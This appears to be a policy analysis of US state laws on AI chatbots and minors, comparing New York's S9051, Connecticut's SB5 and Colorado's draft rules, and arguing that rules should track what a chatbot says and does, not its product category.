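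From January, New York's second statute will give companies a stronger incentive to avoid the rules. A company that breaks the statute's rules for minors could have to pay damages, shut down its chatbot and destroy data, the Associated Press reports. The statute also prohibits flattery and messages that encourage secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of its categories are broadly worded or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company that can't tell whether "great question!" counts as flattery has a good reason to want its product outside the law, even if it doesn't want to manipulate children.

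## Writing rules that survive repackaging

Legislatures could write laws around what a chatbot says and does instead of what kind of product it is. A company would then gain little by turning its companion chatbot into a game or a coach, because the same rules would apply to all three.

### The argument for following conduct

The argument has five steps:

1. The harm that chatbot laws address comes from what a system says and does to its users.
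2. A company can change the deployment wrapper and leave what the system says and does much the same.
3. A law that depends on the product category will therefore treat some equally risky products differently.
4. Lawmakers should treat equal risks equally unless they have a good reason not to.
5. So the law should depend on conduct, meaning what the system says and does.

The claim about where harm comes from is mostly right, but harm depends on the listener too. "I'd care. I'm always here for you" means one thing to a novelist trying out dialogue and another to a four-year-old. Harm can also build up over months of replies that each look harmless, so a rule applied to one reply at a time may miss it.

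Some wrappers change a model's conversations with users, as a good filter does, but a new name alone does not. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the US technology policy group Public Knowledge, notes that Character.AI gave under-18s a separate, more restrictive model before it ended their open-ended chat. In *Fortnite*, by contrast, neither the surrounding game nor the famous persona of the Darth Vader character stopped players from getting it to swear. Wrappers can reduce risk, but calling a product a "game" doesn't show whether its wrapper does.

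Context also changes the risk, as Irvin and colleagues argue about games that deal with grief. This is a good reason to consider context when deciding what a studio must do, but a weaker reason to exempt every game.

The best argument for categories is that they are easy to apply. A studio knows before launch that it is selling a game, but it needs months of testing to find out whether its innkeeper character makes lonely children dependent on him. A category works well if it tracks the risk closely and is hard to fake, as with a bot that can only answer billing questions. Most categories in the chatbot laws track the risk poorly and are easy to fake once the product contains a general-purpose model.

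The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one it reaches. Lawmakers can reasonably use categories to decide who bears the expensive duties, but a category alone shouldn't exempt a product that can hold the conversations the law is about.

The table compares the main remedies, using the four products in the running example and a child as the user.

| Remedy | Effect on the four products | Main cost |
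|---|---|---|
| Ban for minors on companions foreseeably capable of harm | Bans all four, unless an exclusion saves the innkeeper | Minors lose useful chatbots too |
| Preventive measures that meet industry standards | Probably covers all four, but may allow the reply | Protection is only as good as the standards |
| List of prohibited features | Prohibits the reply in all four | Catches fiction and harmless kindness |
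| Exclusions only for products that lack risky abilities | Exempts none of the four | Simple service bots become more rigid |
| Duties on the model's developer | Makes one company partly responsible for all four | Hard on developers of freely downloadable models |
| Product liability | Allows a claim over any of the four after an injury | Slow and unpredictable |
| App-store checks | Reaches the chat app and the game, but may miss the side panel and the bear | Stores have to classify products |
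| Anti-avoidance clause | Affects only products reshaped to escape the law | Motive is hard to prove |

### Connecticut's abandoned ban

A ban based on what a chatbot could do is very hard to escape by repackaging. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) quotes a version of Connecticut's bill that prohibited companies from providing an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" any of eight harms. The harms included encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic interaction and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy.

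Users can get almost any general-purpose model to agree with a false belief. DLA Piper warned that the rule might effectively ban chatbots for minors, the same concern that led California's governor to veto AB 1064.

The law that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted does not contain the ban, which Tobey and colleagues still described in September. It requires an operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 to have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a list of harmful conduct. The list still includes offering mental health services, with some exceptions, but compliance now depends on the operator's precautions instead of what the bot could foreseeably do.

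The list also includes manipulative techniques, such as excessive praise, feigned loneliness when a child wants to leave, and encouraging secrets from parents, but only if the technique "is intended to extend interaction". A line like "I'm always here for you" may well bring a child back the next day, but the Attorney General would have to show that someone intended it to. A model trained to please its users could produce that line without anyone at the company intending it.

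The Act doesn't define "industry standards" either. If most companies do little, an operator can comply by doing little. Tobey and colleagues mention that several organisations, including Common Sense Media and the Better Business Bureau, are working on voluntary standards. These could supply the missing definition and would then partly determine what the law requires. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* raises a similar problem with the Act's crisis protocol, which must use "evidence-based methods" that the Act doesn't define.

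### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's second chatbot statute, S9051, comes closest to covering systems based on what they do. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The signed version, as printed by the New York State Senate, covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if the system has no memory, persona or connection with companionship.

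The statute prohibits twelve kinds of feature for minors. Besides the promotion of suicide and sexually explicit output, they include:

- suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living character, or has human emotions;
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- presenting output as the chatbot's own opinion, or making emotional appeals;
- flattery;
- using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.

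"I'd care" suggests an emotion, and "I'm always here for you" implies a relationship. It is therefore unlawful to give a child this reply in the chat app, the game, the side panel or the bear. An operator can't rely solely on a user's claim to be an adult, so it must give the version for minors to anyone whose age it hasn't established.

Read literally, the statute prohibits more than the innkeeper's reply. It prohibits him from suggesting to a child that he is human, even as a fictional character. A talking dragon would also violate it, because a dragon is alive. The legislature probably didn't intend to ban generative characters from children's games, but the text has no exception for fiction.

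The memory rule also covers some useful conduct. Brinsa gives an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. The statute may prohibit the chatbot from using the earlier mention to warn her. In another of the Forum's examples, a chatbot says it is proud of a child for confiding in it, and it is unclear under the statute whether that is encouragement or illegal flattery.

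The prohibition applies to features that produce such output "at any point" in an interaction, and the Forum says it is unclear whether a single unexpected reply is enough to violate it. The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If every prohibited reply counted, a chatbot that gave one in every 10,000 conversations with minors would commit 100 violations per million conversations, for a maximum penalty of $2.5 million. California's second statute, SB 1119, generally requires "reasonable measures", so an operator can defend itself under that statute by showing what it did to prevent the reply.

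The prohibitions in New York's S9051 cover nearly every chatbot, but the law doesn't require a crisis referral, the duty that matters most in the running example. The state's 2025 law does require one, but it covers only systems that meet the narrow behaviour test. The side-panel assistant could therefore answer a suicidal child with "What happened?", never mention a helpline, and probably comply with both laws.

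### Exclusions that a product has to earn

S9051 exempts a chatbot that a company provides solely for customer service, or for efficiency, research or technical help, but only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A company therefore couldn't exempt a general assistant by calling it a productivity tool. The furniture shop's bot would lose the exemption if it could talk to a widow about her husband, whereas under New York's 2025 law it could still be exempt.

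This closes most of the gap that purpose wording leaves, but the shop must either stop the bot from discussing anything but furniture or find out how old its customers are. As with "cannot" in the exclusions for game characters, it is also unclear how effective a filter must be for a bot to count as "unable", since no filter on a general-purpose model is perfect.

Connecticut attaches conditions of this kind to several exclusions. A school tool is excluded only if it "does not provide open-ended conversational companionship". A smart speaker must not be likely to cause emotional attachment, which is a better condition than California's "emotional responses" because a speaker can tell a joke without losing its exemption. But Connecticut also exempts any "narrow, task-specific tool" on a discrete topic if its primary function isn't to discuss mental health. A football chatbot that could discuss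 suicide for an hour would probably qualify, so companies could use this exclusion to avoid the stricter conditions on the others.

### Duties on developers

The four products share a model, so a duty on the model's developer would apply however operators packaged it. The state laws mostly do not impose such a duty, and Connecticut's expressly exempts suppliers that leave the final product to someone else.

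A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead put much of the burden on the developer. As Public Knowledge describes it, a developer whose system caused harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. The deployer would be liable only if it intentionally misused the system or substantially changed it in a way the developer hadn't authorised or anticipated.

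That division suits the chat app, where one company often does both jobs. It suits the bear less well, because the toymaker chose to give three-year-olds a model meant for adults and knows far more than the model's developer about how they play with it. Public Knowledge's own objection is that developers who let anyone download their models can't see or control what others build with them. A small team could face the same liability as OpenAI without the money to defend itself.

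It makes more sense for each company to be responsible for what it controls. Article 25 of the EU AI Act similarly moves duties to whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose. A developer that sells access through its own servers can ask what a customer is building, supply filters suited to children and cut off a customer that ignores them. In PIRG's test, only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors, although asking takes almost no effort. A developer can't supervise a model that people have downloaded, but it can publish what it knows about how the model behaves with children.

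Some laws already apply to large developers regardless of which products use their models. The best-known example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Connecticut has a narrower law with similar whistleblower protections. This approach doesn't address companion chatbots, as the Connecticut law's definitions show. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident, such as one involving a biological weapon or a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

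The death of a teenager after months of conversations with a chatbot falls far below that threshold, and even a hundred such deaths would probably count as separate incidents. Repackaging a model doesn't take it outside these laws because they apply regardless of the product, but for the same reason they require nothing specific of the bear or the chat app. A toymaker can also avoid these laws by using a smaller model trained below that scale.

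### Product liability

Under general product liability law, a company can be liable if a defective design or missing warning injures someone. The families of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer both made such claims. Public Knowledge notes that the two families' legal theories were nearly identical, even though one case concerned a general assistant and the other a companion app.

The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other advocacy groups, builds on the idea that "Chatbots are products, not people". It covers all chatbots and all users, including adults. Its rules would add to existing law on defective products, and they include limits on using personal data to make a chatbot more companion-like and a ban on claiming to give qualified medical or legal advice.

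Liability adapts well to context, since a court can expect more of an AI teddy bear for toddlers than of a document editor. But it comes after someone has been hurt, and the family has to show that the chatbot caused the injury. The settlements in the Character.AI cases also left open whether Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, covers a chatbot's replies. Public Knowledge thinks it doesn't, which seems right because the company's own model generates the replies. In the meantime, a company may have little idea what a jury will expect of it.

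### App stores and anti-avoidance clauses

China assigns some enforcement to app stores. Under the Interim Measures, as translated by Geopolitechs, a store must verify the security assessments and official filings of any app that offers an emotional-interaction service, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. One store can check thousands of small operators that a regulator would never reach. It could also notice when an app with an age rating of 17 has an icon that appeals to children, such as a cartoon bear.

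The check is weaker for products that don't arrive through an app store. A browser maker can add its side panel in an ordinary update, and a toy shop sells the bear, though the app store may review an app that comes with it. The app store also has to decide which apps offer continuous emotional interaction, which leaves a private company to classify the apps, and it may remove any it has doubts about.

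Anti-avoidance clauses are common in tax law, where they let authorities disregard an arrangement made mainly to escape a tax. S9051 has such a clause, but it covers how companies are structured. If related companies arranged themselves "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and this would frustrate recovery, a court must hold them all liable. An operator therefore can't safely put its chatbot in a subsidiary with no money. Another clause voids contract terms that shift liability to the people using the product.

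Neither clause applies to an operator that changes the product instead. A legislature could add a clause that does, such as one denying an exclusion to any chatbot that a company changed mainly to qualify for it and that still does much the same for its users. This would cover a virtual girlfriend relaunched as a role-playing game. It wouldn't affect the innkeeper, whose studio always meant to make a game. But a company's motive would be hard to prove. Dropping the motive requirement would make the clause much stronger, but would effectively turn it into a conduct test.

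### How Colorado's regulator would read a broad standard

Colorado requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to keep a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with minors, and "technically feasible measures" against sexual content. Parents thought this wording too weak, according to Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*. A regulator can make such words firmer by listing what it will look for. In its August 2026 draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law would consider whether the operator:

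- tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors;
- checked that they still worked after a model update;
- monitored the chatbot and acted on users' reports;
- promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

For sexual content, it would also consider whether other companies already use comparable safeguards and whether the operator could have redesigned the service or not released it, so an operator couldn't define "feasible" as whatever is convenient.

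The tests would cover replies implying that the chatbot is "uniquely capable of understanding, supporting, or caring for the minor". Saying "I'd care" to a child who believes that nobody would comes fairly close to implying this.

The draft also interprets the exclusions, quoting their enacted wording. The game clause kept the House's condition that a character "does not maintain dialogue" on unrelated topics. The Senate committee's limit on emotional design also survived in two exclusions, presumably including the one for embedded features.

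Under the draft, the Department would look at a chatbot's name, avatar and memory to decide whether its operator designed it to simulate companionship. It would also ask whether the operator "failed to address" flattery or simulated empathy, which turns part of a design-intent test into a conduct test without changing the statute. This makes the exclusion less secure for the side-panel assistant, whose operator could no longer rely only on instructions about summarising and writing. The assistant's memory and its "I'd care" would count against the operator.

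For games, the Department would consider whether the chatbot is the main or only component. That factor would count heavily against a companion app with a dice game attached. But a distinct part of a larger game can itself count as a game, which may give a studio some room to argue.

The draft restricts memory less than New York does. A minor's chatbot would not remember past sessions by default, but the user could turn memory on in the settings. With memory on, the chatbot could warn the child with the peanut allergy.

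The rules do not appear to be final. The Department published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, but it does not seem to have announced adoption of the rules by early December. The revision may have changed some of these factors. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says the draft kept January 1, 2027 as its effective date. The Department promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

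Chatbot rules are optional in Colorado, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, so the state could begin enforcing the Act without them. Tobey and colleagues think regulators and courts in other states may borrow from the final rules, since none of those states has comparable guidance.

### Overbreadth, free speech and cost

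The objections to S9051 apply to some degree to any law that covers nearly every chatbot. Commenting on an earlier version, the Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that the bill would effectively ban minors from educational and research tools. Sepe (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, called the bill's definitions vague and subjective and wanted it to protect children under 13 instead of everyone under 18. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, predicts that companies may restrict tutoring and homework help.

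These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but the peanut allergy and the dragon show that they have a point. A company that can't tell encouragement from flattery may turn teenagers away. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, argued that lawmakers must act to prevent more deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Preventing such deaths is a strong reason to prohibit the promotion of suicide, but a much weaker reason to stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two essays it prefers.

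Free speech is a more serious difficulty, because almost everything a chatbot does is done in words. The more a law depends on what a chatbot says, the more it looks like a regulation of speech, which US courts examine strictly. Tech:NYC has raised First Amendment concerns about S9051. DLA Piper expected similar challenges to a clause on beliefs and factual accuracy in an earlier version of Connecticut's Act, but the enacted version omits that clause. Public Knowledge adds that broad age limits restrict what minors themselves can read and create. The ban on expressing opinions is probably the easiest part of S9051 to challenge, while a duty to test the product or show a crisis line should be easier to defend. Companies may therefore find it easier to challenge conduct rules in court, even if those rules are harder to escape.

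Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. Irvin and colleagues worry about small game studios, and Crenshaw complains that Colorado hasn't estimated what its rules would cost businesses. Testing a chatbot with realistic scenarios after every model update is routine for OpenAI but a serious expense for a studio of five people. Sharing test sets, or requiring the model's developer to pass on its test results, would reduce that expense.

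Legislatures could avoid much of the trouble by setting a separate scope for each duty. A crisis referral costs little to provide, raises few speech problems and helps adults as well as children, so it could apply to any chatbot that can talk freely with the public, including those inside games, toys and other software. Age checks, audits and limits on emotional design could apply only where testing or actual use shows that people form attachments to the product. The maker of a photo editor would then have to show a crisis line to a user who typed in its help window that they wanted to die, but would not have to check users' ages.
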